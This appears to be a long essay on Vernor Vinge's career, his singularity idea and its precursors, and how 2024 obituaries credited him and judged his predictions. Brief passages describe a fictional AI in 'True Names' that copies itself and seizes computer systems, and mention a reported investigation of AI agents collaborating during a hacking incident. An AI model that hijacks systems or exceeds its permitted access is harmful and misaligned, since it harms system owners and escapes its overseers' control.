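# How Vernor Vinge was reassessed after his death in March 2024

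## Vinge's life, his fiction and his 1993 essay

Vernor Vinge (2 October 1944 – 20 March 2024) was an American mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction novelist. Outside science fiction he is best known for the phrase "technological singularity", his name for the point when smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future impossible for humans to foresee. In a 1993 essay he forecast that people would have the means to create such intelligence within thirty years. He died a year after that period ended, when governments had begun to discuss AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes catastrophe, including human extinction. People who wrote about him then disagreed about what he had been, with some remembering a prophet, some a novelist, and some a founder of concern about AI risk.

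### Career

Vinge was the son of two geographers and grew up partly in East Lansing, Michigan, where his father taught at Michigan State University. He earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics there in 1966, then a master's (1968) and a doctorate (1971) at the University of California, San Diego. Those dates come from the New York Times obituary, as reprinted by Artdaily. In 1972 he began teaching mathematics at San Diego State University. He moved to computer science after he started playing with real computers, and the university lists him as professor emeritus of computer science, with the years 1972 to 2000.

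Vinge published his first story, "Apartness", in 1965, while he was still an undergraduate. For decades afterwards he fitted his writing around his job, working almost entirely in the summers and over Christmas, as he told Blaschke in *Vernor Vinge* (2003), an interview for the magazine Strange Horizons. He retired in 2000 to write full time. He had dreamed that four times the hours would produce four times the words, but three years later he admitted to being "a little disappointed".

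He published eight novels over forty-two years and won five Hugo Awards, which members of the annual World Science Fiction Convention vote on. Three were for novels (in 1993, 2000 and 2007) and two for novellas (in 2002 and 2004). The Times obituary prints the award years next to the titles, so the books seem to have come out a year later than they did. His last novel, *The Children of the Sky*, appeared in 2011. After that he published only two very short stories, in the journal Nature in 2015 and 2017, according to his entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. He died of Parkinson's disease, at 79, in an assisted living facility in the La Jolla area of San Diego.

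### The fiction

Vinge mostly wrote hard science fiction, which tries to stay consistent with known science and reason from it. Early on, he ran into the problem that an author cannot convincingly write a mind much cleverer than his own. "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee that experimenters have raised to human intelligence by connecting it to a computer. The obvious sequel would have been about the first human to get the same treatment. Vinge once tried something of the sort, and John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine Analog, rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge described the rejection in a note to a 1987 collection, and *Vinge law*, a reference page on a mirror of the online forum LessWrong, quotes the note at length. In several later books, he found ways around the problem.

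*True Names* (1981), the novella that made his reputation, is mainly about networks. Hackers who call themselves warlocks meet in a shared virtual world, the Other Plane, and hide their real names from the government and from one another. Vinge got the idea while logged in to his university's computer from home over a 300-baud modem. A stranger struck up a conversation, each tried to work out who the other was, and Vinge finally excused himself by claiming to be a personality simulator. He told Kelly in *Singular Visionary* that he then realised he had just lived a science-fiction story.

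In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few people skip far into the future inside stasis fields, where time stops, and come out to find everyone else on Earth gone. Vinge implies that humanity went through the singularity while they were away, but he never shows it.

*A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) introduced the Zones of Thought, a fictional galaxy in which the highest possible intelligence depends on location. Nothing can think near the core, Earth lies in a Slow Zone where machines stay limited, and godlike minds exist at the outer edge. Human researchers there unwittingly wake a hostile mind that absorbs millions of civilisations. In Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, an interview from about the time of his last novel, Vinge called the zones a "magical assumption" that let him write about starships and human-sized characters without superhuman intelligence taking over the plot.

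*A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) is a prequel that stays inside the Slow Zone. Its characters live thousands of years after progress in hardware and software has levelled off, as Vinge explained in the notes for his *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*. Because it has no thinking machines, one faction enslaves people by inducing a condition that makes them work compulsively. *Rainbows End* (2006) is set closest to the present, in a near-future San Diego where the network reaches everywhere, people appear to one another as three-dimensional avatars, drugs raise intelligence, and a character called Rabbit may or may not be an AI.

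### The singularity, from 1982 to 1993

Vinge said he first used the term "singularity" in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He put it into print the following January, in a column of about 900 words for the popular science magazine Omni. His own list of essays, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, describes the column as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity." The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* quotes the central passage. Vinge wrote that humans will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history will then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He added that a writer who set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

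The full statement came ten years later, in a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, opened with the forecast that people still quote: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." The human era would end shortly after that. By superhuman intelligence he meant any mind, machine or enhanced human, that clearly surpasses the best human thinkers, and he listed four ways of getting one:

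- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with the people using them, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves would count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the first of these is artificial intelligence in the usual sense. About half of the essay is about the others, though some readers remember it as a prediction about AI alone. Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" for work on networks and interfaces, which raises human intelligence instead of building a separate machine mind. He thought this was very likely a much easier route, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. He suggested projects such as chess tournaments open to teams of a human and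 a computer, and interfaces that free people from sitting in front of a machine. He also thought the internet was progressing fastest and might lead to the singularity before anything else did.

Vinge reasoned that if people can build a machine equal to a human, they will soon build a better one. Once such minds drive technical progress, it will speed up and produce, among other things, still more intelligent minds at ever shorter intervals. He compared this to evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, while humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials at far higher speed would be as far from us as we are from the lower animals. Vinge named earlier thinkers who had anticipated parts of this, including the mathematicians John von Neumann and I. J. Good, but he himself insisted that superhuman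 intelligence, rather than rapid progress in general, was "the essence of the Singularity".

In the abstract of his 1993 essay, Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. In the body, he wrote that he believed the creation itself would occur within the same period. Because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making this promise for the previous thirty years, Vinge also gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The essay therefore has two deadlines, 2023 for the thirty-year prediction and 2030 as the latest date he found plausible.

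He based both largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that machines would match the raw power of a brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's window fits almost exactly inside that range. He knew it might be wrong, since a minority at the workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assume, which could leave the computers of 1992 ten billion times too weak. In that case, Vinge wrote, "we might never see a Singularity", and hardware progress would flatten out in the early 2000s.

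Vinge mostly kept to his 2005–2030 window. In the conversation with Kelly, which Elon University dates to January 1995, he gave a looser "within 50 years", which would run to 2045. But when friends asked him in 2010 whether things were on schedule, he went back to 2005–2030. In notes for a talk to an AI conference that July, he still called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the relatively near future (Vinge, 2010).

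### A limit on prediction

Vinge's use of "singularity" can be misunderstood because in mathematics the word often means a point where a quantity goes to infinity. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* starts from that meaning, as Kelly did when he asked Vinge what a function going infinite could mean for a culture. Vinge answered without referring to any infinite quantity. He said that if people make machines as smart as humans, smarter ones will soon follow, and that he called this a singularity because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point."

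He spelled this out in the notes for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, which describe a mathematical singularity as a place where some regularity property is lost, and "Not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". The graph of the absolute value of *x* is a simple example. It falls in a straight line to zero, turns a sharp corner and rises again. Its value at the corner is zero, but it has no slope there, and someone who extended the left-hand side past the corner would get everything on the right wrong. The 1993 essay does contain the phrase "an exponential runaway", but an exponential curve has a finite value at every date.

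Vinge thought the singularity would be unpredictable because of the kind of mind involved. He distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-level mind running very fast, from "strong" superhumanity, a mind better in kind, and asked whether a thousand years of speeded-up dog thoughts would ever add up to a human insight. He thought most speculation was about the weak kind. He told Lightspeed that Mark Twain, brought into the twenty-first century, would understand it within a day or two, but that nobody could explain it to a goldfish, and that people like us would be in the goldfish's position after the singularity.

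The limit therefore depends on who is looking. A friend in robotics told Vinge that the future would be perfectly intelligible to anyone who was getting smarter along with it, and that he planned to be one of those people. Vinge granted that someone using intelligence amplification could be in that position. He also varied in how much he claimed. In 1995 he described the future to Kelly's readers as "completely unknowable", but in the 2005 notes he called it merely "less knowable/predictable than before". The weaker wording is easier to defend, because Vinge kept making claims about what lay beyond the singularity, usually by analogy with the rise of humans among the animals. In 2010 he thought the run-up to the singularity should be more tractable than its aftermath, and he had only ever offered dates for the run-up.

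### AI in March 2024

When Vinge died, AI had been front-page news for a little over a year. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023, about two weeks before the thirtieth anniversary of the NASA symposium. By March 2024 Google and Anthropic had released rival models. These systems, now several generations old, could write working code, pass professional exams and talk about nearly anything, but they also made up facts and lost track of long tasks. Few people would have called them superhuman in Vinge's sense, but they were far more capable than most of the public had expected to see so soon.

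Public worry about AI had also grown by the time Vinge died. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The British government held an international summit on AI safety in November. The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act on 13 March 2024, one week before Vinge's death. The Times obituary mentions a more immediate fear among ordinary people, that the technology would replace them. Vinge had expected this too, and listed "automation replacing higher and higher level jobs" among the symptoms of an approaching singularity.

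Vinge's death would have been news in science fiction in any year, but in March 2024 it also reached people who had never read *A Fire Upon the Deep* and had spent a year hearing about chatbots and extinction. They learned that Vinge, a novelist in San Diego, had predicted in 1993 when superhuman intelligence would arrive. One of his deadlines had passed in spring 2023, and the other was 2030.

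## The first reports of his death and whom they credited with the singularity

David Brin, a science-fiction novelist and a friend of Vinge's, announced the death on Facebook on Wednesday 20 March 2024. Most reports over the next two days took the news from that post, directly or secondhand, and most quoted it. The quoted passages don't mention the singularity, so reporters and bloggers described Vinge's part in it in their own words. Some credited him with inventing the idea, and others only with spreading it.

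### From one Facebook post to the headlines

File 770, Mike Glyer's science-fiction news blog, was among the first to report the death. By 01:08 on 21 March a reader had posted a link to the report on Hacker News, a site where programmers share articles. Glyer briefly summarized Vinge's career and then quoted three passages from Brin's tribute. In the first, Brin called Vinge a "titan in the literary genre that explores a limitless range of potential destinies". In the second, he answered people who had accused Vinge of optimism. The third was about their friendship, which had survived much political disagreement, and Vinge's membership of the Killer B's, Brin's circle of fellow writers. Neither these passages nor Glyer's summary mentions the singularity. Only two of the many commenters mentioned it, one of them writing "Not to mention the singularity stuff".

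Other sites copied both halves of Glyer's report. Dead in a Decade (2024), a blog post dated 20 March, repeats File 770's list of awards, followed by the same extract from Brin. On 21 March the website Boing Boing copied Glyer's sentences about the first story, the doctorate and the retirement word for word. It also introduced Vinge as a "Triple Hugo Award-winning author", which leaves out the two Hugos he won for novellas. A month later, *Science fiction master Vernor Vinge dead at 79* (Pam, 2024) repeated Boing Boing's version.

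The technology news site Ars Technica published the report that did the most to give Vinge a title, calling him the father of the singularity concept. Its writer took the news of his death and the "titan" sentence from Brin and a remark about *True Names* from Glyer, then added a short history of the singularity, which neither had supplied. According to that history, Vinge "first coined the term" in its technological sense in 1983, borrowing it from the physics of spacetime, and expanded on the idea in his 1993 essay.

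Ars Technica's description of Vinge as the father of the singularity concept spread quickly. Kaj Sotala posted the article to LessWrong, the online forum of the rationalist community, on 21 March. The post's title, *Vernor Vinge, who coined the term "Technological Singularity", dies at 79* (Sotala, 2024), credits Vinge only with the term, but its text opens with Ars Technica's sentence about the father of the concept. *Vernor Vinge, Father of the Tech Singularity, Has Died At Age 79* (Slashdot, 2024), posted on the technology news discussion site on 22 March, consists almost entirely of text from the same article.

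The Verge, another technology site, also relied on Ars Technica and named it as the source. In an item of 21 March, which TechYes has reprinted, it called Vinge the "creator of the concept of the technological singularity". It mentioned only the 1993 essay, leaving out his use of the word over the previous ten years, and predicted that people would remember him mainly for his fiction.

Other outlets drew directly on Brin's tribute. TheWrap, which covers the entertainment business, quoted only him. Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI 'Singularity,' has died* cited the Facebook post as confirmation of the death and used the second half of the "titan" sentence. *Vernor Vinge, 1944—2024* (2024), in the science fiction and fantasy magazine Reactor, and Liptak's *RIP Vernor Vinge* also quoted the sentence. In Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, the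 economics writer Noah Smith, who had exchanged a few emails with Vinge, told readers to start with the version of the tribute on Brin's blog.

The sentence from Brin that several of these pieces quoted was one close friend's opinion of Vinge's storytelling, written on the day Vinge died, though readers who kept seeing it might have taken it for a general verdict. It is good evidence of how Brin felt about Vinge, but not of who thought of the singularity. A headline writer who called Vinge the father of the idea could not have got that from the widely quoted lines.

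### What the reports called him

Writers who knew the field well mostly credited Vinge with less than the technology press did. In *Vernor Vinge Has Left The Galaxy*, posted on 21 March 2024, the novelist Michael Swanwick said Vinge would probably be best remembered for taking von Neumann's "then-obscure idea of the singularity and making it a household word", but he preferred to celebrate the novels. Reactor quoted the novelist John Scalzi, who placed Vinge "among the first to write and talk about" a technological singularity.

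The philosopher Max More helped found modern transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to go beyond human biological limits. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he called Vinge the first to explain and popularise the concept of the singularity in public, and added that Vinge himself had credited I. J. Good.

*Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024), in the science fiction trade magazine Locus, was an exception among the specialists in saying he was noted for "introducing" the concept of the singularity. A 22 March news item from SF Encyclopedia (2024) called him a prophet, which credits him with foresight but leaves open whether he originated the concept.

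| What the words claim | Who used them | The words |
|---|---|---|
| He originated the idea | Ars Technica, as copied by Slashdot | "father of the technological singularity concept" |
| He originated the idea | The Verge, as copied by TechYes | "creator of the concept" |
| He brought the idea in | Locus | "introducing the technological singularity concept" |
| He named it | Sotala | "coined the term" |
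| He was an early thinker on it | Popular Science | "one of the first prominent thinkers" |
| He was an early writer on it | Reactor | "one of the first writers" |
| He explained and spread it | More | "the first to publicly explain and popularize" |
| He spread it | TheWrap | "popularized the idea" |
| He spread von Neumann's idea | Swanwick, on Flogging Babel | "making it a household word" |
| He foresaw it | SF Encyclopedia | "prophet of the Singularity" |
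| Nothing about the singularity | File 770 | "many influential hard science fiction works" |

The two strongest labels, "father" and "creator", are not independent, since The Verge got its story from Ars Technica. Popular Science is hard to classify. Its article used "one of the first", but its headline described Vinge as a science-fiction author who "warned" of the singularity, which concerns his attitude toward the idea rather than who had it.

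### What von Neumann and Good had already said

Stanislaw Ulam used the word "singularity" in May 1958, in a tribute to his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, who had died in February 1957. The tribute appeared in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. In it, Ulam recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". He wrote that these changes seemed to be carrying humanity towards "some essential singularity", beyond which life as people knew it could not continue.

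The phrase "essential singularity" comes from a single sentence in which Ulam summarized what von Neumann said. Ulam did not put the phrase in quotation marks, so it may be his own. Both men would have known its technical meaning. In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. If von Neumann did choose the phrase, he may have been thinking of a breakdown in prediction, which is close to what Vinge later meant, but Ulam's sentence is too short to settle that.

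Ulam's sentence also differs from Vinge's idea about the cause. It describes technology and ways of life changing faster and faster, with no mention of machines that think. Vinge quoted it in full in the 1993 essay and made the same objection, that von Neumann seemed to be "still thinking of normal progress". Vinge thought that without minds better than ours, the result would be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

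The objection grew stronger with time. In March 2008 the entrepreneur David Orban interviewed Vinge, and he published the transcript after Vinge's death in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024). Orban suggested to him that von Neumann and Ulam had developed the concept in the 1940s. Vinge replied that everything came down to "making or becoming things that are smarter than humans". Without that, he said, progress too fast for people to understand, which was von Neumann's idea of the singularity, probably would not happen either.

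By 1965, I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker in Britain, had published the mechanism that Vinge needed. "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", which appeared in the series *Advances in Computers*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities" of any man, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those would design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion,'" which would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided the machine was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the end of the twentieth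 century.

Vinge's argument that human-level machines would lead to a runaway is nearly the same as Good's, as he acknowledged. He wrote in 1993 that Good "has captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins. This is slightly unfair to Good, whose condition that the machine be docile shows that he had at least noticed the problem of control, though he gave it one clause and Vinge gave it several pages.

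By 1965, one author had published the word and another had published the mechanism, but neither passage linked the two. For the spread of the idea between the 1960s and the 1980s, Vinge's essay cites four works: a 1966 book by the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén, published under the name Olof Johannesson; Greg Bear's 1983 story "Blood Music"; and Vinge's own "Bookworm, Run!" and Omni column. Vinge also pointed to Gunther Stent, who argued in a 1969 book that progress was coming to an end. He noted that Stent had acknowledged, on page 137, that the arrival of transhuman intelligence would be enough to upset this forecast.

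### The 1982 panel and the 1983 column

Vinge gave several consistent accounts of how he came to use the word "singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes one from Locus in January 2001, in which he said he first used the term "technological singularity" on the 1982 panel. It had occurred to him there that if people ever got a human-equivalent intelligence, "very soon things would be very different". He said the creative drive would no longer come from humans, which would make what followed "in some sense unknowable". The ideas behind the term, he said, were ones he "had been talking about and others had been talking about earlier".

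Vinge told Blaschke that the panel met at Carnegie Mellon University. When Lightspeed's interviewers introduced him as famous for coining the phrase, he answered, "I used that term first, I think", and said that the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and several science-fiction writers had been on the panel.

In the 2008 interview, Vinge told Orban that he first met Hans Moravec, the friend in robotics who planned to get smarter along with the future, at this conference. He said Moravec "already knew all this" and agreed with everything in his talk, "except I wouldn't use the term 'singularity' for it". If Vinge remembered this correctly, at least one person in the room had already reached the same conclusions in 1982, and only the name was new to him.

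This evidence is limited because it all comes from Vinge, and the Locus account dates from nineteen years after the event. The consistency of his retellings lends them some support, though a person can repeat a mistaken memory consistently. None of them seems boastful, since Vinge himself included the "I think" and the story about Moravec, which makes him look less original.

The printed record starts with page 10 of the January 1983 issue of Omni. Vinge wrote there that once people had created minds greater than their own, "human history will have reached a kind of singularity". He believed it "already haunts a number of science-fiction writers", since it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. He doesn't put "technological" before the word in this passage. "A kind of singularity" also reads like an attempt at a comparison, which he explains with a black hole in the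 same sentence, and nothing in it suggests that he was repeating an existing term.

Vinge's column is the earliest example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, whose editors ask readers to send an earlier one if they can. Their definition begins with technological innovation that radically transforms society, then narrows to machines that outpace people. Ulam's sentence of 1958 might qualify as an earlier example because it fits the first part well enough, though only Vinge's column fits the second.

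Swanwick's tribute implies that Vinge got the word "singularity" from von Neumann, but Vinge's account to Locus suggests otherwise. In that account he first mentioned Ulam's recollection when he reached the NASA paper, for which, he said, he "also tried to look at precursors". He probably found the passage in about 1992, ten years after the panel, and was surprised to see his own word in it. The 1993 essay also sounds surprised that "Von Neumann even uses the term singularity". As a mathematician, Vinge may have come across Ulam's tribute earlier, in the mathematical journal that published it, and forgotten it. But he never spoke as if he had borrowed the word, and he made a point of crediting von Neumann once he knew of the earlier use.

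### The mistaken date of 1993

Several writers, including a LessWrong commenter in the days after Vinge's death, have dated the coinage to his 1993 NASA essay. That is ten years too late, because he had used the word in his Omni column in January 1983. Other people were also using it well before the essay appeared. In April 1989 the writer Marc Stiegler had a character in Analog ask, "Have you ever heard of Singularity?", and explain it as a time in the future that Vinge had envisioned. One of the two File 770 readers who mentioned the singularity remembered hearing Vinge talk about it in Santa Cruz before *A Fire Upon the Deep* came out, which means 1992 at the latest.

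The error is much older than the obituaries. The economist Robin Hanson, who organised an online debate about the idea in 1998, wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that Vinge had begun speaking about it in the 1980s and collected his thoughts into a "first article on the topic in 1993". That is defensible if a 900-word column does not count as an article. History of Information's reference page *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* makes a plainer mistake. It dates the Omni column to January 1993, which would place it two months before the NASA symposium. It also says Vinge gave the name "Singularity" to the creation of "the first ultraintelligent machine", which is Good's phrase.

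The later date is easy to believe because the 1993 essay is the text people have read. It is free online, Vinge allowed anyone to copy it, and More helped to reprint it in *The Transhumanist Reader*. Its title also includes "Technological Singularity", whereas the well-known passage from *Omni* has only "singularity". One could reasonably credit the essay with establishing the full phrase in print, but the word and the idea behind it were already in the *Omni* column.

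### Coined, created or popularised

Vinge can be credited with coining the phrase "technological singularity", which by his own account he first said in 1982. No one has a better claim to it. His claim to the word "singularity" alone, as a description of where technology is taking human history, is weaker because Ulam had used it that way in print in 1958. Ars Technica wrote that Vinge first coined the term "as related to technology in 1983", which is a year late by his own account and 25 years late if Ulam's use counts.

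Calling Vinge the "father" or "creator" of the singularity credits him with the idea as well as the name, and the record does not support that. I. J. Good had described runaway machine intelligence when Vinge was still an undergraduate. Vinge acknowledged this in 1993, and Katie Hafner's August 2001 profile in The New York Times described him as "humble about laying intellectual claim" to the singularity. His own contribution was to conclude from Good's mechanism that people cannot foresee what happens once minds better than theirs are in charge, and to give that conclusion a name that stuck.

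The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who did more than anyone else to popularize the singularity, described the division of credit well in 2005, the year *The Singularity Is Near* came out. He told the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology that von Neumann had had the idea of a singular event half a century earlier, but that this was "simply a casual comment", and that Vinge "worked out some of the key ideas". Ars Technica quoted this remark, which corrects its headline, in the same article that called Vinge the father of the concept. Kurzweil had built his career partly on Vinge's idea, but that would hardly have led him to understate the debt to von Neumann in Vinge's favour. The remark leaves out Good, who also deserves some credit for working out the idea.

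"Popularised" is the safest verb in the tributes, but it makes Vinge sound like someone who passed on another person's finished theory. Von Neumann had left only a sentence, and Good had described a mechanism without the horizon. Vinge was also not the only person to popularise the idea. In April 2011, after a computer had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, a New Yorker writer introduced the singularity as Kurzweil's term. Vinge told Orban in 2008 that he did not think the idea had "consciously impinged especially" on educators, politicians and the general public. Swanwick's "household word" was truer of science fiction and the technology industry, where Scalzi also found the concept common, than of the general public.

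Reference works still describe Vinge's role differently. A March 2026 version of Wikipedia's article, preserved on Kris Yotam's wiki as *Technological singularity*, credits him with popularising both the concept and the term, first in his 1983 Omni column. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, in an entry updated in January 2026, credits him with putting the concept forward in his 1993 paper. Wikipedia's version is better on both his role and the date.

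## How newspapers judged his predictions

Vinge had named the singularity and predicted when it would happen, and he had spent four decades describing near futures in enough detail for readers to check them. The longer obituaries treated him largely as a forecaster. They agreed that he had foreseen much of life online but were less sure about superhuman intelligence. None of the three outlets that discussed his timing gave the dates he had stood by, 2005 to 2030.

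### Online life in *True Names*

Sandomir's New York Times obituary, *Vernor Vinge, innovative science fiction novelist, dies at 79* (2024), mentioned *True Names* before the singularity in its first sentence. He called the novella an early glimpse of what became known as cyberspace. As evidence that it had come true, he cited Katie Hafner's 2001 Times profile, in which she wrote that the story's pseudonymous characters and other elements of online life "now seem almost ho-hum" and that in retrospect the book seemed "prophetic". The Times had therefore judged this prediction correct 23 years before Vinge died, and Sandomir repeated that judgment.

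The Guardian's obituary of 29 March also started from the novella, "one of the first sci-fi stories to predict an internet", opening with the 1979 online chat with a stranger that gave Vinge the idea. Pam (2024) copied this opening in *Vernor Vinge obituary*.

That anecdote makes the prediction look a little less remarkable. Vinge was teaching networks and operating systems at the time, and he had just seen that people online would hide who they were. ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, had been running since 1969. The Guardian's "one of the first" is about right, since other writers had already imagined networks. Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946) put a linked terminal in every home, and John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) followed a fugitive hacker across a continental data network.

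Vinge's own contribution was to work out what would follow if much of life moved onto the network. In *True Names* a person's legal identity becomes the thing most worth protecting. The government learns who Mr. Slippery really is, and that is enough to force him to hunt down another warlock. Anyone who has seen the owner of an anonymous account exposed will recognise the situation. In 1981 few people outside universities and large companies had ever logged in to anything, so this was a real and specific forecast.

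*True Names* also contains predictions that turned out wrong, which the obituaries left out. Its warlocks attach electrodes to their scalps to enter the Other Plane, a network they experience as a fantasy landscape. Most people instead came to use the internet as pages of text and pictures on a screen. A reader who knew the novella only from these obituaries would think its predictions were more accurate than they were.

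### Cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence

The most generous assessment came from CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site. Its 22 March column, *Remembering 'True Names' Author Vernor Vinge* (2024), introduced him as "prophetic about the age of artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency" and compared him with Nostradamus. The comparison is an odd compliment for a forecaster, because people can fit Nostradamus's verses to nearly anything.

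The columnist's case that Vinge predicted cryptocurrency is thin. The column describes no digital money in *True Names*. Near the end it quotes Vinge's remark that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", then praises Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown person or group who created Bitcoin, for giving the industry a good start. A better argument, which the column only touches on, is that Vinge influenced the people involved. The cypherpunks, activists who promoted cryptography to protect privacy and whose ideas fed into Bitcoin, knew the novella well, and one of their founders, Timothy May, wrote an essay for a 2001 reissue of it. But if readers of a story go on to build something like it, the story partly caused the resemblance, which is then weaker evidence of the author's foresight.

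CoinDesk went further on artificial intelligence, claiming that the novella anticipated "essentially the entire field", but researchers had been working in that field under that name since 1956. The story does include a striking AI. The National Security Agency made this "personality simulator", which copies itself, absorbs the world's databases and causes havoc online and off.

The column's best evidence comes from Marvin Minsky rather than Vinge. Minsky, who had been on the 1982 panel with Vinge, wrote in an afterword to *True Names* that he was convinced "the days of programming as we know it are numbered". He expected people to tell computers what they wanted instead of spelling out every step. He also took the story to be about how people cope with things they do not understand. The columnist applied that to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, whose inner workings are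 obscure even to the people who build them. Both of Minsky's remarks have held up well, and Vinge deserves some credit for writing the story that prompted them.

### The word "cyberspace"

TheWrap wrongly credited Vinge with popularising the term "cyberspace". William Gibson introduced the word in his 1982 story "Burning Chrome" and made it famous with his 1984 novel *Neuromancer*. Vinge's own name for cyberspace, the Other Plane, never caught on.

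Sandomir had the order right, since Vinge described cyberspace in 1981 and Gibson named it a year later. Popular Science called Vinge one of the first prominent thinkers to conceptualise cyberspace, which is defensible because the claim is about the idea rather than the word. SF Encyclopedia singled out *True Names* as the most prophetic of his works and found in it an "early vision of Cyberspace", which is defensible for the same reason.

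TheWrap wrongly credited Vinge with the name "cyberspace," though he did have an early version of the idea. Several reporters made the reverse mistake about the singularity, crediting him with the idea when he had supplied the name.

### AIs that take over computers

The economics writer Noah Smith made a more interesting claim about *True Names* than any newspaper did. In the novella, as Smith summarised it on Noahpinion, an AI can hijack any computer system it is allowed to talk to, unless another AI stops it. Smith thought this would have seemed "almost comically ignorant" to a cybersecurity expert in the 2000s, but that perhaps it no longer does.

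An expert in the 2000s would have had good reason to laugh at cyberpunk fiction, which portrayed hacking as a wizards' duel. Cleverness alone doesn't get an attacker into a computer. The attacker needs a particular flaw in a particular program, and finding one used to take skilled people much patient work, which the fiction left out.

Smith changed the verdict in 2024 because language models were helping to write more and more of the world's software. This is suggestive at best, because helping to write code is still some way from breaking into other people's machines. By late 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had published better evidence in a short investigation of how AI agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents that work together during a break-in are much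 closer to Vinge's story than anything Smith could point to. They still fall well short of an AI that can seize nearly any machine it can reach, so Smith was right to say "perhaps".

Smith also credited the novella with predicting that AIs would always need more computing power and that computing power would always be scarce. He could have said this with more confidence, since AI companies were already competing for chips by 2024.

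Smith was less convincing when he generalised that Vinge's visions have "an uncomfortable habit of seeming silly for a few decades", and then suddenly look inevitable. He was discussing "The Ungoverned", a 1985 story in which governments become obsolete because ordinary people can build nuclear weapons at home. That hasn't happened, but by Smith's rule the prediction is only early, and the same could be said of any prediction that hasn't come true.

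### *Rainbows End* and the year 2025

*Rainbows End*, published in 2006, is a fairer test of Vinge's predictions because it is set in a specific year, 2025. On 21 March 2024, the day after he died, a science-fiction fan blog listed what the novel got wrong as well as what it got right, which the newspapers had not done.

One newspaper credited him with three correct predictions: small payments of the kind Uber later made familiar, wireless broadband nearly everywhere, and hackers who can track people through the signals their devices give off. It counted three others as misses. Driverless cars were not ubiquitous, Alzheimer's disease had no cure, and few people wore augmented-reality goggles, which lay computer images over what the wearer sees.

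Some of the hits on the list were harder to predict than others. Many cafés and homes already had wireless internet by 2006, so Vinge only had to extend a trend, but it was harder to foresee, before smartphones, that people would be tracked through their devices. Driverless cars, which the list counts as a miss, were already partly a hit in March 2024, when Waymo was selling rides without a driver in Phoenix and San Francisco. Vinge had the technology about right but expected it to spread sooner than it did.

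The two remaining misses still count as misses, and they matter more to *Rainbows End* than any of the hits. Its main character is an old poet whom new medicine has brought back from Alzheimer's, and nearly everything he then has to learn depends on seeing the world through computerised contact lenses. At the end of 2025 there was no cure for the disease, and most people were still looking at phones. The philosopher Max More, a friend of Vinge's, wrote in his tribute that the world of the novel "is very nearly here", which is truer of its network than of its medicine or lenses.

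Vinge's predictions were best where he could reason from networks, the subject he had taught, and from what people do once they are connected. They were worse on medicine and on how quickly a technology would reach everyone. His 1993 forecast was about when a technology would arrive, so the accuracy of *True Names* supports it less than the word "prophetic" suggests.

### "That prediction has not come true"

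The newspapers reached opposite conclusions about Vinge's forecast that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would then end. Sandomir quoted the forecast and wrote, "That prediction has not come true," although AI had advanced far enough for some people to fear that it would replace them.

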